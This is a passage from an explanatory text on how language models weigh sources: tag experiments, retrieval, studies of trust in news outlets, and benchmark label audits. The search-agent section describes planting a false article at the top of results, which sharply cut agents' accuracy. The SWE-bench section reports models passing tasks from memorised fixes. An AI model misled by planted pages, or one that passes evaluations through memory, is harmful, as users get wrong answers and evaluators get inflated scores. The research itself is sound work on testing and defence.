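Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated the two by splitting the training into stages in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They studied how far a model internalises a statement, meaning how far it treats the statement as true when answering later questions. A model that has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should send a visitor looking for the tower to Rome.

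The experiment used Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions on each person. The researchers replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases. They also made up two tags, each a random string of six characters, to represent two sources.

In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions and on questions with their answers, each as a separate document. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so a question about what xyz did had the answer "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers, so abc might be defined as Socrates while the answers about abc described somebody else.

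In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases for new people, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. This stage included no questions, so it gave the model no reason to treat the two tags differently. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. They repeated the whole experiment 20 times, each time with new tags and aliases and a new division of the people.

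The model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant, and it was larger when the question asked directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well but later made more use of those tagged reliable.

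Definitions from the unreliable source still had some influence. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on people with false definitions than on people with no definition, even though its training data included answers that contradicted the false definitions. Merely training on an alias and a name side by side seems to link them a little.

The test with direct questions also produced a result that nobody has explained. The researchers gave some of the second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. The model answered direct questions about these aliases better than questions about aliases with the reliable tag. If the first stage had taught it to trust the reliable tag, it should have done worse with the new one. When the researchers ran both stages together, the model did do better with the reliable tag than with the new one. So the experiment shows that one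 source gained influence relative to the other, but not that a good record always gives a source more influence than no record.

### What the tags leave open

In the main experiment, one tag was always right and the other always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less consistent in steps. When each tag was right half of the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the questions. The more informative the tags were, the more they influenced the model. When one tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the other wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model internalised the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's correct ones, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the correct ones.

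This is a reasonable way to treat a source with a good record, but it can also lead a model to inherit the source's errors. That can happen without anyone intending harm, though the researchers point out that an attacker could exploit it. They also warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings might look reliable because so many texts agree with them. In this experiment, "reliable" means consistent with the rest of the data, and disagreement-based methods for rating sources can also detect only that consistency.

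It is unclear why this happens. A training step that makes the model better at predicting "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" may or may not also raise the probability of "Queen" as the answer about xyz, depending on the direction in which it changes the parameters. One possible explanation is that, for definitions with the reliable tag, the first stage makes the updates for a definition and for its questions point in more similar directions. Measurements support this explanation, since the two updates were more similar in direction under the reliable tag even for definitions that the model had not yet trained on.

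Another idea is that the model stores both kinds of definition and looks up only those with the reliable tag. The researchers tried to tell which tag an alias's definition had carried by reading the model's activations while it processed a question about that alias, but they couldn't when the words were in the standard order. The model therefore probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers, and more of the difference seems to arise while it is learning the definition.

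The effect also appeared in several other language models and in an image classifier. It was stronger in larger language models and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It also depended on details that shouldn't matter for trust, such as word order. The effect vanished when the definitions gave the name before the alias, which is consistent with the known failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn that B is A. The researchers describe all their datasets as toys and leave real training data to later work.

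### Recording who said what

A tag or an address doesn't change the sentence that follows it, so training still rewards the model for continuing "a goldfish's memory lasts three" with "seconds", even when the forum's address comes first. Contextualisation rewrites the text to report the claim, as in "A user of this forum wrote that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds", so the new sentence is true even if the claim is false.

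LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, plans to use this in a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own and to estimate how likely statements are to be true. One part would propose theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

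Contextualised data presents ordinary text as claims, along with whatever is known about who made them. It reserves a separate wording for verified statements, such as proved theorems. Users then put their questions in the verified wording to ask whether something is true, rather than what people would say about it.

For most questions, the training data contain claims but no verified answer. The model is meant to treat the truth as a hidden cause and infer which facts would best explain why people wrote what they did. In the goldfish example, if the model has learned from other, verified cases that forum users repeat a popular saying equally often whether it is true or false, their 68 posts are equally probable under either answer and do not change the odds. If the reference pages also all rely on one study, and such studies are right 90 per cent of the time, even starting odds become 9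 to 1 for "months". The model would then give "months" a probability of 0.90, although only 30 per cent of the documents give that answer.

The safety argument applies the same reasoning to people's motives as to myths. People write to persuade, flatter and deceive, and a model trained to continue their text learns to do the same. If the data instead record a lie as something a person said, the model has to explain why the person said it, perhaps by their interests, and the training does not push it to adopt the lie. A system that answers only with honest probabilities could then check the plans of other AI systems and block the dangerous ones.

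That depends on several assumptions. The verified statements must be correct, and there must be enough of them on enough subjects for the model to learn how truth and testimony are related. What it learns from questions that people can check must also hold for questions that they can't. And the model must learn the intended meaning of the verified form rather than "what a careful checker would accept", which fits every verified example equally well and differs from the intended meaning only where the checkers are wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), before LawZero existed, and nobody has a general solution.

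The 2025 paper is a proposal and reports no trained system. The experiments with tags provide some of the closest evidence, which is mixed. They suggest that a model can learn to treat statements differently according to a marker attached to them, but the effect was small, and the unreliable definitions still had some influence.

In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not", so that the model read that one alias was a certain person and another alias was not. The "is" statements had more influence than the "is not" statements when the model was asked directly for the name, but not when it was asked about the person's life, such as the country they lived in. If an explicit "not" made so little difference on those questions, adding "a user wrote that" to a claim might not stop a model from learning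 the claim as fact either. The researchers were fine-tuning a small model, though, and pretraining on contextualised text from the start could give different results.

Rewriting the web would also take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to write a topic of a few words for each document, which took roughly 1,500 GPU hours, about as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Contextualisation would require a model to rewrite the documents themselves and identify who is claiming what. That model is another source that can be wrong. If it presents a forum joke as a sincere claim, or a quotation as the writer's own view, the training data will attribute to the writer a claim they didn't make.

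## Weighing sources when a model answers from documents

When rewriting the training data is impractical, a developer can still choose what text a model receives just before it answers. In retrieval, a search program finds documents that match the user's question and adds their text to the prompt. The museum could leave the painter's wrong birth year in the model's parameters and supply the school record whenever somebody asks about her.

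A document may contradict what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. If the model always follows the document, its answers are only as accurate as the pages the search returns, but it gains nothing from reading them if it never does.

### How far an answer should move

Take a question with two possible answers. From its training, the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. It then reads a document that says B, from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time on questions of this kind. By the odds rule for combining labellers, the model should multiply its own odds for B by the source's odds of being right:

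odds for B = (0.3/0.7) × (0.8/0.2) = 1.71

The probability of B rises to 0.63, and A falls to about 0.37. If the source is right 50 per cent of the time, the multiplier is 1 and A should stay at 0.7, however confidently the document is worded. A source that is right 20 per cent of the time divides the odds for B by four, so A should rise to 0.90.

With more than two options, the model should switch to the source's answer when the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. This rule of thumb assumes that the source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, and that the model divides its remaining probability evenly among the options it didn't choose. In the example, 0.8 is higher than 0.7, so B becomes the better answer.

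All this assumes that the document adds new evidence. If the model got its 0.7 from the same website during training, or from pages that copied it, the calculation counts one piece of evidence twice.

### Learn2Discern

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models revise their answers more for good sources than for bad ones. Its test, Learn2Discern, uses questions with numerical answers, such as the pupil-teacher ratio in Haiti in 1984. The researchers ask the model for a number, tell it that a certain news site gave a different one, then ask again and record the second answer. The number attributed to the site is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

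The 132 real news sites fall into six groups of 22, one for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. Each site's reliability score combines ratings from several services. The main measure is the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model's answer moved. A second measure is how often the answer moved further for the more reliable site in pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier.

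Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, reliability made almost no difference, with a correlation of about 0.03 overall and no more than 0.06 for any model. In the paired comparison, the models moved further for the more reliable site 51 or 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Popularity had about twice the influence, but its correlation was still tiny, at 0.07. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

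Some of this weakness comes from the measures. The size of a change also depends on the question's scale and on how far off the claim is, which weakens the correlation. The paired comparison avoids this problem, but it counts each tie as half, and ties must be common because the models kept their first answer in 48 per cent of trials.

One variation suggests that the measures aren't the main problem. When models had to rate the site from 0 to 1 before answering, the changes in their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, and those ratings correlated with the sites' real scores at 0.41. So the models have some information about which sites are reliable and can use it, but they mostly don't unless they are prompted to rate the site first.

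In the basic prompt, the model has only the user's word for what the site said, which might have affected the results. The researchers therefore told two of the smaller models that a web search had verified the quotation, or showed them the claim as a search result. The correlations stayed between 0.002 and 0.037.

Newer and larger models did no better at this. They were, however, more likely to keep a correct answer when the site contradicted it, and they moved their answers further toward claims that were closer to the truth than their first answer. GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92 per cent of the time, the highest figure, but its correlation with reliability was 0.032, compared with 0.06 for the older GPT-4o. A model that reasons better can notice that a number is implausible, but it can't determine by reasoning whether an obscure local news site checks its facts. The newest model tested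 was GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

The models also made the best use of claims on subjects where they were already accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and dataset, the more accurate a model's first answers were, the more often its changes of answer went towards the truth rather than away from it (a correlation of 0.58). This is discouraging for retrieval, which is meant to help where the model's own knowledge is poor.

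### When the prompt states the reliability

A model may have no information about a site's record, but the prompt can include it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They asked each question first without a hint, then with a sentence saying that a source with a given record, such as being correct 90 per cent of the time, had chosen a particular option. That option was always wrong. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that models changed to the wrong option.

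| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma's behaviour is close to what the rule of thumb recommends, although it appears to be the most easily misled model here. Under that rule, a model that is 80 per cent sure of its answer should switch to the answer of a source that is right 90 per cent of the time and ignore the other two sources. Gemma answered only 59 per cent of the questions correctly without a hint, so it could improve a great deal by following a source that really was right 90 per cent of the time. The experiment includes only cases in which the source is wrong, so it counts the errors that come from following a good source but not the correct answers gained.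 Gemma's mistakes came from relying on a false description of the source, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the description was false.

Qwen's results are harder to defend. It switched about as often for a source that is usually wrong as for one that is usually right, so the figure in the prompt had no visible effect. GPT-5.4 may have trusted sources too little. It answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, so it arguably should have switched more often for a source with a 90 per cent record. But Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure how sure the models were of each answer, so we can't tell which model came closest to the right amount of trust. They also don't report how often models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so some of the low switching rates may be ordinary instability.

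Descriptions without numbers also affected how often the models switched. The four models together switched 41.1 per cent of the time when the sentence attributed the wrong option to a subject expert, and 12.5 per cent of the time when it attributed the option to most people who had seen the question.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models with what an ideal reader would calculate. They ran each question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, to estimate the probability of each answer. On a question with four options, a source with reliability r should multiply the odds of the option it names by 3r/(1 − r). The multiplier is 57 for a reliability of 95 per cent, 1 for 25 per cent (chance) and 0.16 for 5 per cent.

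Small versions of Qwen and Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters, responded far too little to the source's stated accuracy. Raising it from 5 to 95 per cent should have increased the multiplier 361-fold, but increased it only about 4.3-fold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma. Both models also moved towards the hint when the stated accuracy was 25 per cent, and even when it was zero, which logically rules out the hinted option.

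When the prompt said plainly that a professor thought the answer was *not* C, both models gave C much lower odds. But they apparently didn't treat a hint from a source that is always wrong as evidence against the option it named. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of that option by a typical factor of 1.6. For a hint from the user's dog, the factor was at least 7.

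On average, a hint changed the models' odds for an option by roughly the same factor whether the option had started out likely or unlikely, as Bayes' rule requires, but the factor was the wrong size. This error may have an understandable cause, since people seldom mention a source in conversation if they think it is worthless. The models were also very small, so the result is weak evidence of how a large one would treat the same hints.

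### Preferences for named outlets

Most documents come with a publisher's name rather than a reliability percentage. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content in different words, attached an outlet's name to each, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets and mostly agreed on which ones. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

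Some of these preferences are sensible. When choosing research papers, the models picked the New England Journal of Medicine 96 per cent of the time for medical papers but 19 per cent for computer vision papers. Others depend on details that shouldn't matter. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when the label was its name, but 53 per cent when the label was its account name on X. If a model recognises sources mainly by how their names look, it could trust an impostor with a similar name.

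Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents articles from the left, centre and right side by side. Each model had to choose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the preferred names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. The swaps show that outlet names influence the models' choices, but whether that much influence is justified depends on how accurate the outlets are.

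Names have a similar effect when they appear in a picture. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave an image-reading model news pages that differed only in the masthead and asked whether each was a credible, trustworthy news source. When only "yes" and "no" were counted as answers, the probability of "yes" ranged from 99.8 per cent for the New York Times to 1 per cent for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of eight outlets mostly matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings (correlation 0.88), but it rated the Daily Mail too highly.

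Liao and Cao also report that the newspaper's name carried about 1.8 times as much weight as signs of bad sourcing in the article. But they asked about the news source, and one badly sourced article is limited evidence about a newspaper with a long record. Asking whether the article's claims were true would be a fairer test of whether the name overrides the evidence.

These strong preferences seem to contradict Learn2Discern, where the site's name hardly mattered. The difference probably lies in the task. Asking which story has higher standards, or whether a source is credible, prompts the model to draw on sources' reputations, whereas asking for Haiti's pupil-teacher ratio doesn't. That would fit the jump in Learn2Discern when models had to rate the site first.

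### Search agents and planted pages

A search agent is a model that writes its own queries and decides which results to open and when to stop. It can check one page against another, which should protect it from a single false page. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web* on four worlds of invented people, companies and events, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, so the agents had to rely on what they read.

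In half of the runs, the researchers planted one plausible false article at the top of the first list of search results. Everything else stayed the same, and the agents could make up to 100 rounds of searches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Agent | Without the planted article | With the planted article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
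| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| People | 98 | 93 |

The agents could have discovered the error, because several independent articles supported the true claims and usually only the planted one supported the false claim. But GPT-5 averaged only 6.61 searches and page reads when the false article was present, compared with 6.45 when it wasn't, and the agents remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

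Shah and Ozgur think that the agents rely too much on whatever comes first, but they tested the planted article only in first place. The researchers had also written this false article specifically for the topic of the question, while no single true article contained a complete answer, so an agent might have believed the false one just as readily in fifth place.

The human figures come from a small sample of questions in one world, which is enough to show that the questions were answerable. The agents were all OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-5, and their plain prompt didn't tell them to look for corroboration.

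### Asking for a rating, or supplying one

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to consider the source. In Learn2Discern, asking for a rating first raised the correlation between real reliability and the change in the answer from about 0.03 to 0.089, which is still close to zero. It also made the response longer, since the model writes a rating and a reason before its answer.

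The wording of such prompts needs testing. Another of Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompts, which described the task as Bayesian updating, also made the models more sensitive to reliability. But it made them revise their answers too much in general, so they gave up correct answers more often. A vague instruction not to favour any outlet failed in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but a specific instruction worked in another of their experiments. When they told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price in choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 70 per cent of the time, up from 48.4 per cent.

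A retrieval program can also attach a reliability score to each document, so that the model doesn't have to depend on what it learned about the site's reputation in training. None of these studies measured how much real scores improve answers from real documents. The experiments with stated reliability suggest that the improvement would depend on the model, since the stated figure strongly affected Gemma-4-31B's answers and had no effect on Qwen3-32B's. Somebody has to produce the scores and keep them up to date, and expert ratings don't cover most small sites. The program must add the score itself, because otherwise the publisher of a false page could claim that it is right 99 per cent of the time.

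If a model handles the scores badly, ordinary software can do the arithmetic. The developer asks the model for its answer and confidence before it reads any documents, then uses the model only to extract what each document claims. The software multiplies the odds, which always gives 0.37 for the example with A and B. This method requires a short list of possible answers and a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. The software must also count copies of the same page as one source.

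### Leaving documents out

A retrieval program can drop the documents from the least trusted sources before the model reads anything. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this in *AuthorityBench* on 120 yes/no questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages. A model scored the ten sources from their web addresses alone, then answered using only the highest-scoring pages. For comparison, it also chose pages by their relevance to the question or their apparent usefulness. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model kept three pages.

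| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant | Most useful | Most authoritative source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 71.8 |

Keeping one or five pages also helped, and the gains over using all ten ranged from about 6 to 18 percentage points. The method adds one short request per question, because the model scores all ten addresses together. Choosing the most relevant pages made most of the models worse, presumably because a page that promotes a medical myth can be relevant to a question about it.

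With 120 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points, but all five models improved. The gain would probably be smaller in everyday use, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which unreliable sites often give plausible wrong answers, and a mix of well-linked and poorly linked sites. With all ten pages, the models were right only slightly more than half the time.

They call the quality the models scored "authority" and define it mainly by PageRank, a measure based on links between sites. The filter worked surprisingly well, given that the Google researchers had found PageRank almost unrelated to accuracy. But the model never saw the PageRank scores. It was instructed to judge credibility, professionalism, official certification and public recognition, and on medical questions a model that favours hospitals and government agencies will often be right.

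Such a filter also removes true claims from little-known sources. Yao and colleagues give the example of a respected academic blog that few sites link to but that is more authoritative on its subject than a large news aggregator. They did not measure how many true claims their filter removed, but the loss can be large. Suppose a search returns 700 claims from well-known sites, 90 per cent of them true, and 300 from little-known sites, 60 per cent of them true. Dropping the little-known sites raises the share of true claims from 81 to 90 per cent, but discards more than a fifth of the true claims (180 of 810). The loss would be worst on subjects that only little-known sites cover, such as a village's history or a rare piece of equipment.

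Weighting keeps these claims but gives them less influence. If the only source on a yes/no question is a site that is right 60 per cent of the time, its claim raises the probability of that answer from 50 to 60 per cent, and the model can report the claim as weak evidence. If a site that is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees, its claim far outweighs the first. Yao and colleagues mention methods by Deng, Hwang and their colleagues that reduce the influence of less reliable documents, but did not compare their own filter with them. Weighting needs better estimates of reliability than exclusion does, because it depends on how reliable each source is and not just on how the sources rank.

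### Training on track records

Fine-tuning could teach a model to adjust its trust without a special prompt. Yao and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues, who trained models on documents with credibility labels. Ashkinaze and colleagues have released about 280,000 training questions but have not trained a model on them, so their work doesn't show whether the improvement would last. Of the four remedies, fine-tuning requires the most resources, since it needs a labelled dataset and a training run for every new model.

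Learn2Discern varied a site's reliability and the correctness of its number independently in its trials, so a reliable site was no more likely than an unreliable one to be correct. This design suits a test, but a model trained on such trials would learn to ignore the source. In training data, a site with a 90 per cent record should be right in 90 per cent of its examples. Cross-entropy would then reward the model for shifting its probabilities as far as the odds rule requires.

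Rewards can also teach a model to follow an uninformative source. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model to respond to hints from a strong source and from one that carried no information. They then rewarded it equally for following either source, and it began to follow the useless one. Human raters who prefer answers that agree with them could have a similar effect on chat models, though the researchers don't claim to have shown this.

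A model can learn how reliable particular sites are, or it can learn to use a reliability score supplied with each document. Learning about particular sites saves the work of supplying scores, but what the model has learned goes out of date when a site changes hands or its standards slip. It also brings back the risk from the experiments with random tags, in which a model absorbed the trusted source's false statements along with its true ones. Supplied scores can be changed without retraining the model, so an editor who learns that a site has begun to publish invented quotations can lower its score the same day.

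## Testing whether a trained model has inherited errors

Even with cleaned labels and rated sources, some errors will get into a model, and its developer needs to find out which. The usual test is to hold back part of the dataset before training, then count how often the model's answers match the labels in that part. This test is poor at detecting inherited errors because the same labellers or websites supplied both the training and test data, so a model scores higher when it repeats their mistakes, as with the crowd's labels for tweets.

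### Two models and 60 wrong labels

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and 60 of the recorded labels are wrong. Two models take the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 940 correctly labelled questions | 880 | 900 |
| Errors repeated on the 60 mislabelled questions | 45 | 10 |
| Score on the recorded labels (%) | 92.5 | 91.0 |
| Score on corrected labels (%) | 89.5 | 95.0 |

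On the recorded labels, model A gets credit for 880 + 45 = 925 answers and model B for 900 + 10 = 910, where the 45 and 10 are answers that repeat a wrong label. On a yes/no question, a model that doesn't repeat a wrong label must give the right answer, so the corrected totals are 880 + 15 = 895 for A and 900 + 50 = 950 for B. A developer who sees only the recorded labels would choose A, the worse model.

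The recorded score differs from the corrected one by the number of label errors the model repeats minus the number it avoids, divided by the number of questions. This adds 3 percentage points to A's score and subtracts 4 from B's. A model that made no mistakes would score 94 per cent on the recorded labels, and only a model that repeats some of the label errors can score higher.

The 60 mislabelled questions are more informative on their own. A repeated 45 of the errors (75 per cent) and B repeated 10 (17 per cent). Every model makes mistakes, so some repetition would happen by chance. A was wrong on 6.4 per cent of the other questions and B on 4.3 per cent. At those rates, A would have repeated about four of the 60 errors and B about three. Both models repeated more than that, A by a much larger margin.

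Part of the excess may come from hard questions, which can mislead both the labellers and a model that never saw their labels. The tester can check this by giving the same 60 questions to a similar model trained on labels from another source. If that model also makes 40 of the same errors, the questions are probably just hard.

### An audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten well-known test sets, which researchers have often treated as correct. Six of the sets contained images, three text and one audio. They used confident learning to pick out suspect labels and showed each one to five crowd workers. For the two largest sets, they checked only a random sample of the suspect labels this way. The workers could choose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both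 or neither. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label.

On average, 51 per cent of the suspect labels turned out to be wrong. This put the average error rate of the ten sets at 3.3 per cent or more. Individual rates ranged from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1 per cent for a collection of quick sketches, with ImageNet at 5.8 per cent.

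These figures are minimums, because the crowd workers saw only labels that confident learning had flagged. Experts later reviewed 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged and found problems with 16 per cent of them, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20 per cent. In more than half of those cases, however, the recorded label and another label both fitted the picture, as when a photograph of a desk and a lamp is labelled "desk". Whether such labels count as errors depends partly on how an error is defined.

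Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on ImageNet as a whole, but it greatly changed their ranking on the pictures where the workers had agreed on a different label. On these pictures, a large model called NASNet ranked first by the recorded labels but 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last place to first.

Such pictures made up 2.9 per cent of the original test set. Northcutt and colleagues also calculated that if this share rose to about 9 per cent, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. They suggest that large models can fit the labellers' habits more closely, but leave open whether the models learned those habits from the training labels or whether developers kept choosing designs that happened to do well on the flawed test.

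How the researchers chose the pictures may also explain part of the reversal. For ImageNet, confident learning used ResNet-50's predictions, and a picture entered this group only if the workers preferred the suggested label to the recorded one. This selection favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably ResNet-18, which has a similar design.

### Benchmark audits in 2026

More recent benchmarks for language models often have an answer key or a program that marks the answers, and these contain errors too. When the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it estimated that 7 per cent of the problems had errors, according to the institute's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

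In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together these make up 42 per cent of the original 350 problems.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required details the description didn't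 mention, such as a particular function name.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that 59.4 per cent of the whole benchmark was faulty. But that figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it had chosen from those that o3, a strong model, often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions are a common reason for failing, so they were probably overrepresented in the audit. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, and doesn't show how many of the other 362 are faulty. Those 362 would include problems whose tests are too lenient, because o3 would usually have passed them.

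OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one task required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Passing an unfair test can therefore suggest that a model has seen the answer, much as repeating a wrong label can suggest that it has learned from the same labellers.

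OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on them, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their labels marked 249 as broken. The two counts are 27 and 34 per cent of all the public tasks, so OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

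The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since the sound tasks make up only 70 per cent. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that lenient tests accepted. The audit gives no count of how many came from lucky guesses or from memory.

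### Building a better test

To detect inherited errors, a tester needs correct labels based on evidence other than that behind the training data, such as the shop's own record of the messages it sent. For the painter's birth year, the tester would check the original documents instead of another biography.

The tester should choose the questions at random and determine the correct answers before looking at any model's output. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to check only the questions on which the model disagrees with the recorded label. Model A disagreed with 15 of the 60 wrong labels. Correcting only those 15 would raise its score from 92.5 to 94.0 per cent. Its true accuracy is 89.5 per cent, but the 45 errors it repeats would stay in the answer key and be marked correct.

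The tester then keeps both labels for every question and separately scores the questions where the labels differ. If 6 per cent of the recorded labels are wrong, the tester has to verify about 1,700 questions to find 100 wrong labels. Even then, if the model repeats half of those errors, the estimated repeat rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Sampling more heavily from subjects where errors are common reduces the checking needed, but the repeat rate then describes only those subjects.

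When a question has more than two possible answers, a test should count correct answers, repeats of the recorded error, and other wrong answers separately. For example, the answer that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds repeats the myth, but "one day" is a different mistake, and removing the forum posts from the model's training data wouldn't necessarily correct it.

A language model's answer can also change with the wording of the question, so the tester should ask each question in several ways and collect several answers to each version. Counting how often the false answer appears is safer than checking whether the right answer is more probable than one preselected wrong answer. The second method made Krestnikov's models look better than they were.

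### Questions built on misconceptions

Nobody has a list of the wrong statements in a language model's training data, but popular misconceptions are a reasonable guess. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests models on these misconceptions. It can reveal a problem that other tests miss. For example, Gao and colleagues' ordinary model got worse on TruthfulQA during training while improving on average.

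TruthfulQA is now better suited to comparing older models than to certifying new ones, because its questions and answers have been public for years and developers can train on them. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of five training datasets. After ordinary training on the five, Llama-3-8B's score on TruthfulQA rose from 20 to 72 per cent, and Qwen-3-8B's rose from 14 to 63 per cent. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Whatever the cause, a high score from a model trained on such questions is weak evidence that it is free of misconceptions the test doesn't include.

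A new test should use questions that the model's developers haven't seen. It should also include popular beliefs that sound like myths but are true, such as the belief that bananas are slightly radioactive. Without them, a model that contradicts every popular belief would get a perfect score.

### Agreement with trusted publishers

Comparing a model's answers with what trusted publishers have written, such as a news agency or an encyclopedia, takes much less work. But this measures agreement with the publishers, who make errors of their own. Suppose a publisher is right about 95 per cent of a set of yes/no questions. A model that copied the publisher would agree with it 100 per cent of the time, and so score higher than a model that always answered correctly, which would agree 95 per cent of the time. If the model also trained on that publisher's articles, the test has the same weakness as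 held-out labels.

Publishers' corrections are useful for testing whether a model has inherited errors. Each correction pairs a published error with the right answer, so a tester can turn it into a question and check which answer the model gives. The error should have appeared before the model's training data ends and the correction afterwards, so that the model could have learned the error but not the correction. However, corrections mostly concern names, dates and figures, and they don't cover errors that nobody has noticed.

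### Reciting a claim and reasoning with it

A model may answer a direct question falsely but not use the false claim elsewhere, or answer correctly but still use the false claim elsewhere. Suppose a model correctly says that the painter was born in 1910. To test whether it still uses the false year, 1901, a tester can ask whether she was old enough to be a university student in 1921. She would have been 11 if she was born in 1910 but 20 if she was born in 1901, so "yes" suggests that the false year still affects the model's answers.

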